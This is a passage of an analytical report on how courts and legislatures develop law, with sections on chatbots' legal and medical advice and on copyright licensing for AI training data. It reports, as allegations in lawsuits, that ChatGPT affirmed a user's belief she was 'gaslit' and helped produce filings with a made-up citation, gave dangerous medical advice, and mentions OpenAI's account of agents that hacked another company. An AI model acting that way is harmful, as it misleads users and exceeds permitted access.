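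For a while, precedent limits the temptation to side with the copier, because a court that upholds a patent makes it more likely that later courts will have to do the same. But each such ruling adds less constraint than the one before, since precedent already binds most later courts, while the gain from siding with the copier does not shrink. After a limited number of firm rulings, the courts that still have a choice side with the copier and describe the case in front of them as an exception. Anderlini and colleagues say that case law has then matured, and it never reaches the best rule.

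Suppose the right ruling in a patent case is worth 10 and the wrong one 4. Courts always rule correctly on cheap inventions, but on expensive ones they rule correctly only when precedent binds them, which is two-thirds of the time. A statute that upholds every patent is right only for the expensive inventions. If half of all inventions are expensive, the courts average 9 and the statute 7. If nine in ten are expensive, the courts average 8.2 and the statute 9.4. The statute does better when most cases are alike, because a rigid rule then gets few of them wrong. Anderlini and colleagues conclude that case law suits fast-moving fields such as finance and information technology, and that statutes suit slow ones such as agriculture and inheritance.

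The result from Anderlini and colleagues seems to contradict Ponzetto and Fernandez's, but change means something different in each model. In the model by Anderlini and colleagues, the share of expensive inventions stays fixed. The type of case varies from one dispute to the next, the court can see which type it has, and the right answer for each type stays the same. They use this variety to measure how fast a field is changing. In Ponzetto and Fernandez's model, the best rule itself changes, and precedent slows the courts in adapting to it. The models also differ in their assumptions about legislators, who can never correct a mistake in the model by Anderlini and colleagues. If both models are roughly right, courts do well when the facts keep changing but the aim of the law does not, and legislation becomes more useful when the aim changes.

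Fast change also weakens courts within the model of Anderlini and colleagues. A court rules against a copier only because it expects similar disputes to follow. Suppose that siding with the copier gains 3 today, and that ruling against the copier makes it ten percentage points more likely that precedent will bind each later court. If half of the later cases involve expensive inventions, where the right ruling is worth 6 more than the wrong one, ruling against the copier gains an average of 0.3 per later case. The court should do so if it expects more than ten later cases. If the technology will be obsolete after four, it should side with the copier. Rapid change therefore brings more variety, which favours courts, but also fewer repeat disputes, which weakens them. Caution that keeps later disputes from arising reduces repeat disputes without adding variety.

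### Construction disputes, 1970 to 2005

In their construction study, Niblett and colleagues tested whether legal doctrine converges by following the economic loss rule. In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Farnsworth calls the rule's rise the most important development of the past generation in American tort law. The rule bars tort suits over purely financial losses, on the reasoning that people who can bargain with each other should deal with such risks in their contract. If a builder fits windows badly and rain comes in, the owner must rely on the contract to recover the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort if the water ruins the furniture. Courts also apply the rule to claims over faulty software.

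Construction is a good industry in which to look for convergence because it is much the same in every state and its technology changed little over the period. These conditions are close to those under which Ponzetto and Fernandez expect case law to do best. The published study has 461 decisions, four fewer than the 2008 working paper. Niblett and colleagues read each opinion and recorded whether the court applied the rule or made an exception. Some exceptions, such as the one for fraud, are accepted almost everywhere. Others are idiosyncratic, meaning a few courts accept them while others reject them on similar facts. All exceptions should have become rarer if the law was converging on a strict rule, but only the idiosyncratic ones if it was converging on the rule with its standard exceptions.

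Courts applied the rule in about 63% of the cases, a standard exception in 25% and an idiosyncratic one in 12%. The idiosyncratic exceptions fell to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s, then became more common over the last decade of the data. Niblett and colleagues write that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged. States also disagreed with one another. Colorado's courts held that builders owe homeowners a duty in tort, while Utah's held that they do not, and Virginia's courts disagreed in the same way with those of West Virginia and Maryland.

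At least one judge dissented in 19% of the decisions that used an idiosyncratic exception, compared with 9% of those that used a standard one. This counts against the possible defense that the idiosyncratic exceptions were sensible responses to facts the researchers could not see. Changes in what plaintiffs claimed explain part of the later rise in exceptions. Lawyers who kept losing on one theory tried another, and some courts accepted it, so the claims that courts hear can change even when the industry does not.

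The result carries more weight because one of the researchers is Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, who had argued since 1973 that the common law tends towards efficiency and had applied the strict version of this rule in an opinion of his own. But the test is hard for the courts to pass, because 461 decisions over 36 years average only about nine per state. Ponzetto and Fernandez's model also predicts that rules will scatter around the best one, so a rise in exceptions over a single decade doesn't refute it. The disagreement between neighbouring states is harder to explain. Anderlini and colleagues suggest that judges felt sympathy for owners whose warranties had just run out, which is the kind of temptation in their model. They acknowledge that the model predicts exceptions will level off, whereas they actually fell and then rose.

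The law was still usable, because in 88% of the decisions the court applied either the rule or an exception that most states recognise. A company can plan around law that is never fully settled, as long as unusual decisions are rare and not ruinous.

### Mortgage law since before the Civil War

Niblett and colleagues had no statutes to compare with court decisions. *How Do Case Law and Statute Differ?* (Ghent, 2014) compares the two in one field, US mortgage law, where judges created some of the rules and legislatures created others. When a borrower stops paying, state law determines whether the lender can sell the house without going to a judge, how long the borrower has to buy it back after the sale, and whether the lender can pursue the borrower's other assets if the sale doesn't cover the debt. The rule on selling without a judge comes mostly from case law, while the right to buy the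 house back comes entirely from statutes. Ghent traced the rules through old treatises, court decisions and legislation, in some states back to the early nineteenth century.

Case law changed little, and of the 37 states for which Ghent has data from 1863, only nine had substantially changed their position on sales without a judge by 2008. Statutes changed far more often, almost always in favour of borrowers. In the 1930s, many legislatures limited what lenders could recover beyond the house itself. They were more likely to do so where many farms were in foreclosure, and the share of credit from out of state also helps predict which ones acted. Whenever such a law was meant to cover existing mortgages, judges protected the contracts. Ghent doubts that the flexibility of common law explains why countries that use it have better developed financial markets. She finds that case law responds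 less to populist pressure than statutes do.

In the model by Anderlini and colleagues, courts give in to the person in front of them, while the statute stays fixed. The roles were reversed in American mortgage law, where legislatures gave in to borrowers in distress and judges stood firm. The model's results depend heavily on the assumption that legislators never change a rule once they have written it, which fits this history badly.

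Ghent's study is better evidence that court-made rules can last than that they last because courts made them. Some of the most durable rules in its data are statutes, since the legislatures of Kentucky, Indiana, Kansas and Iowa had all banned foreclosure sales without a judge by 1861. The rules also cover different subjects. Lenders can adapt to almost any foreclosure procedure by changing the interest rate, so they can accept the existing one, while a farm crisis makes it politically urgent to let people keep their homes.

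Courts kept the same foreclosure rule for over a century but could not settle the economic loss rule in 36 years of construction disputes. A likely reason is that whether a foreclosure procedure is allowed is nearly a yes-or-no question, and lenders write the procedure into every contract, so a reversal would upset thousands of existing loans. The economic loss rule has vague boundaries, and each sympathetic homeowner gives a court a reason to move them. If so, an early ruling on whether a chatbot is a product might last for decades, while courts would keep disputing what counts as adequate testing.

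### Rules made from striking cases

Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, argue that the disputes that reach a court are neither a fair sample nor a useful one, contrary to what all three models assume. Settlement removes some disputes, and more drop out after trial because losers seldom appeal ordinary verdicts. A tobacco company might settle two dozen suits, accept a dozen verdicts and appeal only the one in which the warnings were clearest and the smoker ignored his own failing health. The appeals court then has to write a rule for all smokers. After spending months on that one case, its judges may see it as typical, because people tend to assume that whatever comes most easily to mind is typical (the availability heuristic).

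Schauer and Zeckhauser's main example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1964. An Alabama city commissioner in charge of the police had sued over a newspaper advertisement by civil rights leaders that contained minor errors, and a jury had awarded him $500,000. It was doubtful that the advertisement had hurt his reputation at all. The Court ruled that no public official could win a libel suit without clear proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the rule would almost certainly have been different if the case had been typical, such as a newspaper accusing a local official of financial misconduct. They accept that it may be a good rule anyway.

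Striking cases also change behaviour without making any law. After a jury found against McDonald's over a customer's burns from hot coffee, restaurants heard about the verdict but not about the similar suits that courts had dismissed, and they did not think about the billions of cups that had hurt nobody. Schauer and Zeckhauser suspect that coffee got cooler across America. Even a restaurant that knew the true odds had a reason to lower the temperature, because customers who had heard about the award would be quicker to sue. So a lawsuit can add to excessive caution as well as relieve it, and a well-known win for a defendant can mislead companies into too little caution.

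Schauer and Zeckhauser do not treat this as an argument for legislation, because legislatures also react to single cases. American laws are increasingly named after individuals, such as Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with the local authorities. The problem is making general policy from a few vivid events, which courts, agencies and legislatures can all do.

Legislators can commission a survey before they vote, though they may not do so. An appeals court has no investigators and depends on what the parties and interested outsiders choose to tell it. Schauer and Zeckhauser argue from examples and psychology, and do not count how often courts or legislatures make mistakes.

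### A technology that changes within months

In the foreclosure and house-building examples, the best rule stayed the same. If it instead moves 5 points on the scale from 0 to 100 between one ruling and the next, courts that move a quarter of the way toward it with each ruling end up trailing it by 15 to 20 points indefinitely. A statute that was perfect when it passed is 20 points off after four intervals, and the gap keeps growing until legislators amend it. Legislators who fully corrected the statute every eight intervals would do about as well as the courts, but eight intervals between appeals rulings on the same question could be a very long time.

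How much this matters depends on what the rule refers to. "Test a system for foreseeable harm before you release it" can stay the same as new models appear, even though the tests change. Anderlini and colleagues expect courts to do well in cases like this, where the facts vary but the aim does not. A rule about how long a chatbot may remember a conversation, or what wording its warnings must use, could be out of date before an appeals court upheld it, and a statute with the same content would become outdated just as quickly. General standards last longer, but they bring back the doubt about what "reasonable" requires.

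The dog-bite model depends on each new fact still mattering when the next dispute arises. If a court takes four years to work out how a feature affects a company's duties and the feature is gone by then, the ruling makes the law more precise about something that no longer exists. Part of the reasoning may still apply to new features, but the gain in accuracy is smaller than it would be for dogs.

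Early rulings may pose the greater risk. The first AI cases to produce appeals opinions are likely to be unusual, for the reasons Schauer and Zeckhauser give, and the foreclosure rules Ghent studied show that an early rule can last a century longer than the conditions that produced it. Mortgage lenders had little reason to reopen a procedure they had already priced into their loans. AI companies and the lawyers who sue them have more reason to keep returning to court, so a bad early precedent on AI should meet more challenges than a bad foreclosure rule did, though it could still survive if most of those challenges end in settlement.

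## Legal and medical chatbots: whether withheld services leave the law untested

If fear of liability keeps AI services off the market, the effect should be easiest to find in law and medicine. States license both professions, so a company whose software gives legal or medical advice risks prosecution as well as lawsuits from people it harms. The licensing rules are also old, vague, and written for human practitioners.

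### Where information becomes advice

Every US state bans the unauthorised practice of law, meaning practice without a law licence. But states define the practice of law differently, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025). Most separate legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice, which means applying the law to one person's facts and recommending what to do. A web page about eviction law is information, but a chatbot that tells a tenant her landlord's notice came too late and that she should raise this as a defence appears to be giving advice. Chatbots easily move from information to advice because users describe their own situations and ask what to do.

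The table applies six states' rules to that tenant. The New York entry follows a federal judge's description in Kaplan (2026), *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*, and the others follow the National Center for State Courts. The last column is an interpretation of the rules, since courts have hardly begun to apply them to chatbots.

| State | What the rule covers | Would it catch the chatbot? |
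|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Representing people in court, or giving paid legal advice, while claiming to be an attorney | No, unless it poses as a lawyer |
| California | Practising law, which no statute defines and courts describe as what attorneys do in a representative capacity | Unclear |
| Georgia | Furnishing legal services or advice, whether by a person or a company | Probably |
| New York | Advice to particular clients, but not general publications | Probably, if a user counts as a client |
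| North Carolina | Any legal service for someone else, except on approved form-filling websites | Probably |
| Texas | Practising law, but not selling software that clearly states it is no substitute for an attorney | Probably not, if it carries the notice |

It isn't clear who would be committing the offence if a chatbot engaged in the unauthorized practice of law. Butler's *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* reports on a webinar where a legal editor at Thomson Reuters argued that AI can't commit the offence because it isn't a person. Nathanael Player, who directs the Utah courts' self-help centre, replied that a company made the AI, and a company is a legal person. Player's answer seems better, but Player did not know whether a company would face any consequence if its chatbot provided legal services.

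Some law on legal software exists because one company, LegalZoom, kept selling it. LegalZoom prepares legal documents online for a fee and has fended off claims of unlicensed practice for more than a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court found that LegalZoom was not practising law, because it only helped customers fill in forms with their own answers.

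In North Carolina, by contrast, the dispute ended in a settlement. The authorities pursued LegalZoom, the company filed a federal antitrust complaint against the state bar, and the legislature later wrote the resulting deal into a statute. A form-filling website may now operate there if a North Carolina lawyer has reviewed every blank template, the company registers with the bar, and it does not limit the damages customers can claim. The settlement prevented a possible precedent but still led to a clear rule. That rule suits chatbots badly, though, because they write the documents themselves and have no blank templates for a lawyer to review.

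### The evidence that fear keeps services away

The National Center for State Courts writes that AI companies work in legal grey zones, "chilled by the threat" of enforcement, but it cites no survey or count of abandoned products. Butler reports that Colin Rule, chief executive of the online dispute resolution company ODR.com, told the webinar that self-censorship is one of the major effects of these rules. Years earlier, a state bar had sent him a letter about unauthorised practice, and he left that market immediately. Butler adds that the pattern repeats across the legal technology industry but gives no other examples.

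These two sources aren't independent either. The AI Policy Consortium, which the National Center for State Courts runs jointly with the Thomson Reuters Institute, is behind both the paper and the webinar, and it wants states to change the rules. The evidence for a chilling effect therefore consists of one executive's recollection and the opinion of people who work in the field. Their opinion may well be right, since companies that quietly drop a product leave no record to count, but it can't show how many firms the problem affects.

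Rule's story shows how a legal question goes unanswered. The state bar never had to prove to a judge that his service was the practice of law, because a letter was enough to stop him. The National Center for State Courts reports that enforcement is infrequent, and that many disputes begin when lawyers report non-lawyers, not when customers complain of harm. The maximum penalties are severe, with up to four years in prison in New York and ten in Texas. Where people fear the penalties but authorities seldom enforce the law, courts will get few cases even if AI companies are no more cautious than anyone else.

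People are getting legal help from general-purpose chatbots on a large scale. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without a lawyer, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT was released. Software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain, but errors alone would not explain a steady rise.

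*Spreading the Risk* gave reasons to expect small firms to carry on despite uncertain liability and large ones to hesitate. The opposite happened in this field, where the specialist withdrew and OpenAI stayed, though one specialist is a small sample. A likely reason is that a licensing authority can threaten a specialist's whole business, whereas legal questions are only one of many kinds ChatGPT answers, and OpenAI would have to make its main product worse to stop answering them.

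### OpenAI's change of wording

OpenAI appeared to pull back on 29 October 2025, when a usage policy took effect that bars people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some lawyers celebrated this as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT, but Bloomberg Law concluded that it was mostly a change in wording. OpenAI said that it had not changed how its models behave, and ChatGPT continued to draft contracts on request.

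The company therefore withheld nothing, but the policy may change who takes the blame. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Bloomberg Law that the aim is to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, said the wording makes it harder to sue for malpractice, which requires some kind of agreement to give legal advice. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, thought OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms, but he didn't know whether the wording would hold up as a defence.

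A policy that does not change the chatbot's answers prevents few injuries. It can reduce the number of rulings only by discouraging injured users from suing or by giving judges grounds to dismiss cases early. It has little force against people who never agreed to it, such as the opposing party in a user's lawsuit.

### Suits that came anyway

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued in federal court in Chicago. Its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) describes a dispute with Graciela Dela Torre, who had claimed disability benefits under her employer's policy. They settled in January 2024, and she gave up all further claims in return for a payment. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her that she had signed that right away.

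As Kalish recounts the allegations, Dela Torre then uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit". ChatGPT agreed that she had, so she fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* lists 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case. When the judge refused to reopen it, she used ChatGPT to bring a new lawsuit. According to Nippon Life, one of the citations in these filings was made up.

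Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for damages, claiming that it induced Dela Torre to break her settlement, helped her to abuse the courts, and practised law without a licence. To prove the claim about the settlement, Nippon Life must show that OpenAI knew of the contract and intentionally brought about the breach. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible for faulty motions (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026) and that ChatGPT is not a lawyer (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argued that software which predicts the next word cannot know or intend anything.

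Nippon Life replied that the defendant is OpenAI itself, which trained the model and is responsible for its own tool. The insurer also alleges that OpenAI knew of the chats through its monitoring. It pointed the judge to OpenAI's own account of an incident in which its AI agents hacked another company, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to have it both ways, because it presents ChatGPT as good enough to help people without lawyers and also as a mere word predictor. But the two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. The harder question for OpenAI is whether a company "knows" what a user has pasted into a chat if its automated systems scan that chat. If courts ruled that it does, the consequences would extend well beyond legal advice.

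The licensing claim may not settle whether a chatbot can practise law. An Illinois statute from the nineteenth century bars unlicensed persons from practising law, and another from 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services. Nippon Life sued under the older statute, although Kalish calls the 1917 one the obvious fit. A judge could reject the claim for that reason without deciding the question. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, and the trial judge's ruling on the motion will not bind any other court.

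People have also sued over medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures and so practised medicine without a licence. She died in 2026, after OpenAI's new wording had taken effect. Both suits are in California state court, and neither appears to have led to a ruling yet.

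The claim that caution prevents lawsuits therefore looks weak for general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI included caveats in its terms, but ChatGPT kept answering and people sued, as others have over suicides and violence. The claim still stands for services that nobody launched, such as a chatbot for managing patients' medication that a company shelved on its lawyers' advice.

### Suing before anyone is hurt

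A company with a shelved service can seek a declaratory judgment, in which a court states the parties' legal rights without awarding damages, before anyone has been injured. Federal courts grant one only where there is a real dispute, so a company can't ask in the abstract whether its product is legal. A letter from a state bar, like the one Colin Rule received, might be enough of a dispute.

A company can also bring a pre-enforcement challenge, which asks a court to rule on a law before anybody has enforced it against the plaintiff. The Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025) sets out the test for free speech cases. The plaintiff must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and must face a credible threat of prosecution. The threat is easy to show because courts generally presume that the state will enforce a law unless it is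 old and disused. The judges also agreed with the trial court that New York enforces its rules on legal practice "frequently", which is hard to reconcile with the National Center for State Courts' description of enforcement as rare.

Upsolve is a nonprofit that wants to help New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. By its account, 70% to 90% of these defendants never respond and lose by default, although many of the claims have no merit. The state offers a one-page form with tick boxes such as "It is not my debt", but some of the other boxes require legal knowledge. Upsolve planned to train non-lawyer volunteers to give free advice on filling in the form, using a 12-page guide. Everyone agreed that this would break New York's licensing rules.

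In January 2022 Upsolve and a South Bronx pastor who wanted to volunteer sued New York's attorney general, arguing that the rules violated their right to free speech. Judge Paul Crotty found that they would probably win and barred the state from enforcing the rules against the programme while the case continued. He applied strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, which requires a law restricting speech to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

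The state appealed, and the Second Circuit did not rule until September 2025. It agreed that the rules restrict speech but held that they do not depend on the message expressed. The rules were therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that a law advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The court cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the district court, where Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed it on 5 March 2026.

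Kaplan accepted that New York could protect the public with lighter training requirements, but under intermediate scrutiny the choice belonged to the state. He considered whether licensing makes sense for people in general who advise others about pending lawsuits, so it did not matter whether Upsolve's volunteers would give good advice. He ruled on the complaint alone and wrote that no outside evidence could show the requirements to be unreasonably burdensome. The Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm that represents Upsolve, calls the programme successful, but the programme's results played no part in the decision. The court's reasoning also made it almost irrelevant that Upsolve was a sympathetic charity giving free advice about a one-page form.

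On 30 March, the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). The next day it reversed an appeals court in a dispute over a Colorado law that bars licensed counsellors from "conversion therapy" with minors. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Round Up April 2026* (2026) describes the question in that case as whether such a law regulates conduct or violates free speech, so the reversal may help Upsolve. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Upsolve v. James*, describe a brief that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed in support of Upsolve. They point out that a volunteer may lawfully advise a debtor on financial strategies but commits a crime by explaining the legal implications of the same debt. Upsolve's second appeal was under way in June, and the question still seems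 open nearly five years after it sued.

The case is less informative for chatbot companies than it looks, because it left open what they most need to know, which is where information ends and advice begins. Upsolve conceded that its volunteers would be practising law, so the judges could go straight to the constitutional question. Kaplan did say that Upsolve could post its whole guide online, including the advice on when to tick each box. A chatbot that asks the guide's questions and then tells the user which boxes to tick does something between publishing the guide and advising in person, and Kaplan did not say whether that would be information or advice.

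A chatbot company could bring the suit that Upsolve didn't, and ask a court to declare that its software gives only information. OpenAI has little reason to, because it already offers the service and the authorities rarely enforce the rules. Winning would change little, while losing could force it to restrict ChatGPT in that state. Parameswaran and Samuel's model predicts that far-sighted defendants will seek clarity, but this prediction applies better to a company waiting to enter the market than to one already in it. Because of the Second Circuit's decision, any company that sues in a New York federal court will have to argue under intermediate scrutiny.

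### Supervised trials in Utah

In 2020 Utah's highest court opened a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can get provisional permission to offer services that would otherwise break the licensing rules. According to the National Center for State Courts, a company may give legal advice directly to the public, even if software does all or most of the work. In return, it submits to the court's authority and reports detailed data on its services, including anything that helps to show whether customers were harmed. The regulator responds when there is evidence of harm.

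The scheme measures harm to customers against an unusual baseline. Player told the webinar that the question is whether a service is better than the "absolute nothing" that people have now, rather than whether it matches what lawyers provide. That is a reasonable comparison for someone facing a debt collector alone. A survey cited by the National Center for State Courts found that Americans resolved only about half of their legal problems over a four-year period.

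Upsolve's lawsuit never produced this kind of information. A regulatory trial can show how often a type of service goes wrong before the state decides whether to allow it generally, and a company that takes part doesn't have to risk an unfavourable court ruling. The data will miss some harm, because a customer who received bad advice may never find out that a better defence existed. Utah's permission also doesn't apply in the other 49 states.

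### What care a company owes after an injury

A company cannot learn how careful it has to be from either kind of early lawsuit or from a supervised trial. A judgment binds only the people who took part in the case, so it wouldn't bind a user who is hurt later. Negligence also depends on details that don't exist until something has happened, such as what the user told the chatbot, what it answered, and what a safeguard against that answer would have cost. Even if a court held that the licensing rules didn't apply to a chatbot, its maker could still be sued for negligence. Conversely, a company can break the licensing rules while giving good advice.

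A jury could compare the chatbot's answer with what a competent doctor or lawyer would have said, or compare the product with what a careful software company would have built. Utah's baseline of no help at all would make many services look good, but it doesn't fit the people in these lawsuits very well. Dela Torre had a lawyer, who gave her the right answer if Nippon Life's account is accurate. The woman with epilepsy was already taking a drug that worked, so without ChatGPT's schedule she might have carried on as before.

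Utah's reports could still help in an injury suit, because they bear on the probability of harm in the Hand formula. But they would help only with the kinds of service that companies were willing to put through the trial.

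## Licensing instead of litigating over AI training data

A company that shelves a legal or medical chatbot leaves the law unchanged. In copyright, however, cautious companies can change the law without going to court, because judges deciding whether someone needed a licence consider whether others buy licences. This is James Gibson's feedback loop, and the dispute over AI training data is a good test of it.

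### How an unnecessary licence becomes a necessary one

Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, imagines a documentary film-maker in Cleveland. She films a homeless former factory worker who sings two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song while holding a copy of *Newsweek*, with the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame behind him. Copyright may cover the song, the magazine's cover photograph and the building. Fair use probably excuses such brief uses, but her lawyer can't promise that. Gibson notes, citing a leading treatise, that in all three of the Supreme Court's major fair use cases, each court overturned the one below it.

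If a filmmaker wrongly guesses that she doesn't need a license, a judge can block her film and award up to $150,000 for each work she copied. Even if she accepts that risk, her insurer and distributor may not. Gibson gives the example of a film that reportedly cost $218 to make and needed another $230,000 in licensing fees before a distributor would take it.

When an AI developer buys licences for training data, the purchase becomes evidence on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the work's market. An owner always loses a possible fee when somebody copies without paying, but that loss should count only if the owner had a right to the fee, which is the question the court is trying to answer. Judges try to avoid this circular reasoning by counting only markets that already exist or that owners are likely to develop. A steady trade in licences is the easiest way to show that such a market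 exists.

In Gibson's example, a user in Year One has an 80% chance of winning a fair use argument but buys a licence anyway. Others do the same, and by Year Three the licences are routine. In Year Four, someone who refuses to pay for the same kind of use has only about a 20% chance of winning. Uses that were once safe now resemble licensed ones, so cautious users start to license those too.

Gibson's best real example involves copy shops. Publishers had persuaded most shops to pay fees for the packs of readings they copied for university courses, but one Michigan shop refused. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against it, relying partly on the fees its competitors were paying. A dissenting judge objected that if the publishers had no right to those fees, the court should not use them to justify more fees.

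In Parameswaran's model, the law stops developing when nobody tests it in court. Gibson's account is that it keeps shifting even then, so a shortage of cases leaves the law more favourable to copyright owners as well as unsettled.

### Gibson's corrections and Asay's reply

In *Rights Accretion Redux*, Gibson (2020) says he had overemphasized risk aversion. Suppose a licence costs 5, losing in court costs 50, and a defence costs 8 in legal fees. A user with an 80% chance of winning expects to pay 18 by copying without permission (a fifth of 50, plus the 8). Even a user who is certain to win pays 8, so users who aren't risk-averse would buy the licence too. Gibson admits that as a consultant he has told clients to license even when he was fairly confident they would win. His correction makes the feedback stronger because it no longer depends on users being risk-averse.

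He was happier to be wrong about whether users could organise. He had expected each user to give in and pay, because refusing gains a user little when everybody else pays. But in 2005 documentary film-makers agreed on a statement of best practices in fair use and persuaded their insurers to accept it. Several other groups followed, and together they changed the custom without a court ruling.

Gibson also discusses the lawsuit that authors and publishers brought against Google for scanning millions of library books. Google asked the court to approve a settlement that provided for licences, but the judge refused in 2011 because the deal went beyond the rights in dispute. Google had to go on litigating, and it won on fair use. Gibson thinks that if the judge had approved the settlement, it might have been impossible for any other defendant to argue fair use.

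Asay (2019), in *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law*, replies that some companies instead copy without permission and defend the copying in court. The search engine Arriba Soft showed small copies of other people's photographs in its results. A photographer sued, and in 2003 Arriba Soft won on appeal over the small copies. Google won on similar facts in 2007. Accolade, a young games company, copied Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. It lost in the trial court but won on appeal. Asay thinks start-ups are especially likely to take such risks, because their founders tend to be overconfident, may not have a lawyer to warn them, and often have too little money to be worth suing at first.

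Asay concedes that his examples are anecdotal, and they show only that risk-takers give courts cases to decide. The Michigan copy shop and the file-sharing service Napster also took risks, and both lost. Each defeat expanded copyright owners' rights more abruptly than a few more licences would have. Risk-takers therefore have to win often enough to correct the drift that Gibson describes.

### AI developers copied first

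Gibson expected little feedback where copying is hard to detect and no insurer or distributor has to approve the finished work. The early years of AI training fit that description quite well, because the copies sat on the developer's own computers and the developer usually released the model itself. As his theory would predict, most developers copied without asking permission. Adobe was more careful and trained its image generator, Firefly, largely on pictures from its own licensed stock library.

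OpenAI signed a licensing deal with the Associated Press in July 2023, shortly after authors began to sue it, and another with the German publisher Axel Springer that December. In 2024 it signed a deal with News Corp worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. That year HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to train an AI model. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

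Fear of lawsuits probably explains some of these purchases, but besides permission to train, the news deals gave developers access to archives, a supply of fresh articles and the right to show extracts in a chatbot's answers. Gibson notes that courts in patent cases give less weight to licences that come with other benefits, or whose price mostly reflects a wish to stay out of court. A judge who did the same here would learn little from the News Corp price about what training rights alone are worth. The HarperCollins offer is better evidence because it was for training.

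The Amazon deal may help the *Times* in its suit against OpenAI, because it shows that a developer will pay for the same articles. Gibson observed that a copyright owner almost always gains from licensing a use that might be fair, since it can later cite the licence in court. Some lawsuits have led directly to licences. Universal Music's settlement with the AI music company Udio in October 2025 and Warner Music's settlement with Udio's rival Suno a month later both came with licensing deals.

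### Two rulings in June 2025

Three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court in San Francisco ruled that training a model on books and scanning the purchased copies were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The authors argued that Anthropic had deprived them of an emerging market in training licences. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop but held that copyright law did not entitle them to it.

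Two days later, in a suit by thirteen authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also refused to count lost licence fees, because counting them would let the copyright owner win this factor in every case. Meta had discussed buying licences before it turned to pirated copies, but that did not change his view. Both judges therefore rejected the step in Gibson's loop where licences become evidence.

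Chhabria, however, thought that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing books and reduce authors' sales, and that this harm could often make unlicensed training illegal. Meta won because the authors who sued it offered no meaningful evidence of this harm. If other courts adopt his theory, developers will need licences for many works, even though nobody has treated existing licences as proof that licences are required.

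The suit against Anthropic ended before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling. He had allowed the authors to sue on behalf of the owners of about 480,000 pirated books. Copyright law lets a jury award from $750 to $150,000 for each work if the copying was wilful, so damages could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. An award of $10,000 a book would have come to $4.8 billion, and a one-in-three chance of losing that much has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, so even a company that wasn't especially cautious could have chosen to settle for $1.5 billion.

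Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. The payment, about $3,100 a book, settles past claims and gives Anthropic no licence for future training, so it is poor evidence of a licensing market. But Mills reports that litigants already cite the figure as a benchmark for damages, and a developer deciding whether to buy licences will notice it.

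More caution at the start might have produced a better precedent. If Anthropic had bought every book it used, Alsup's reasoning would have given it a complete win. The authors could then have appealed on training alone, with no piracy claim for the company to settle. Because Anthropic had pirated some of the books, it settled, and the settlement also ended the dispute over training, which had little to do with the piracy.

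### The start-up that lost on appeal

The first appeals court ruling on AI training came in a suit that Thomson Reuters filed in 2020 against ROSS Intelligence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Three University of Toronto students founded ROSS to build a search engine that answered plain questions with passages from judgments. ROSS asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused to supply a competitor.

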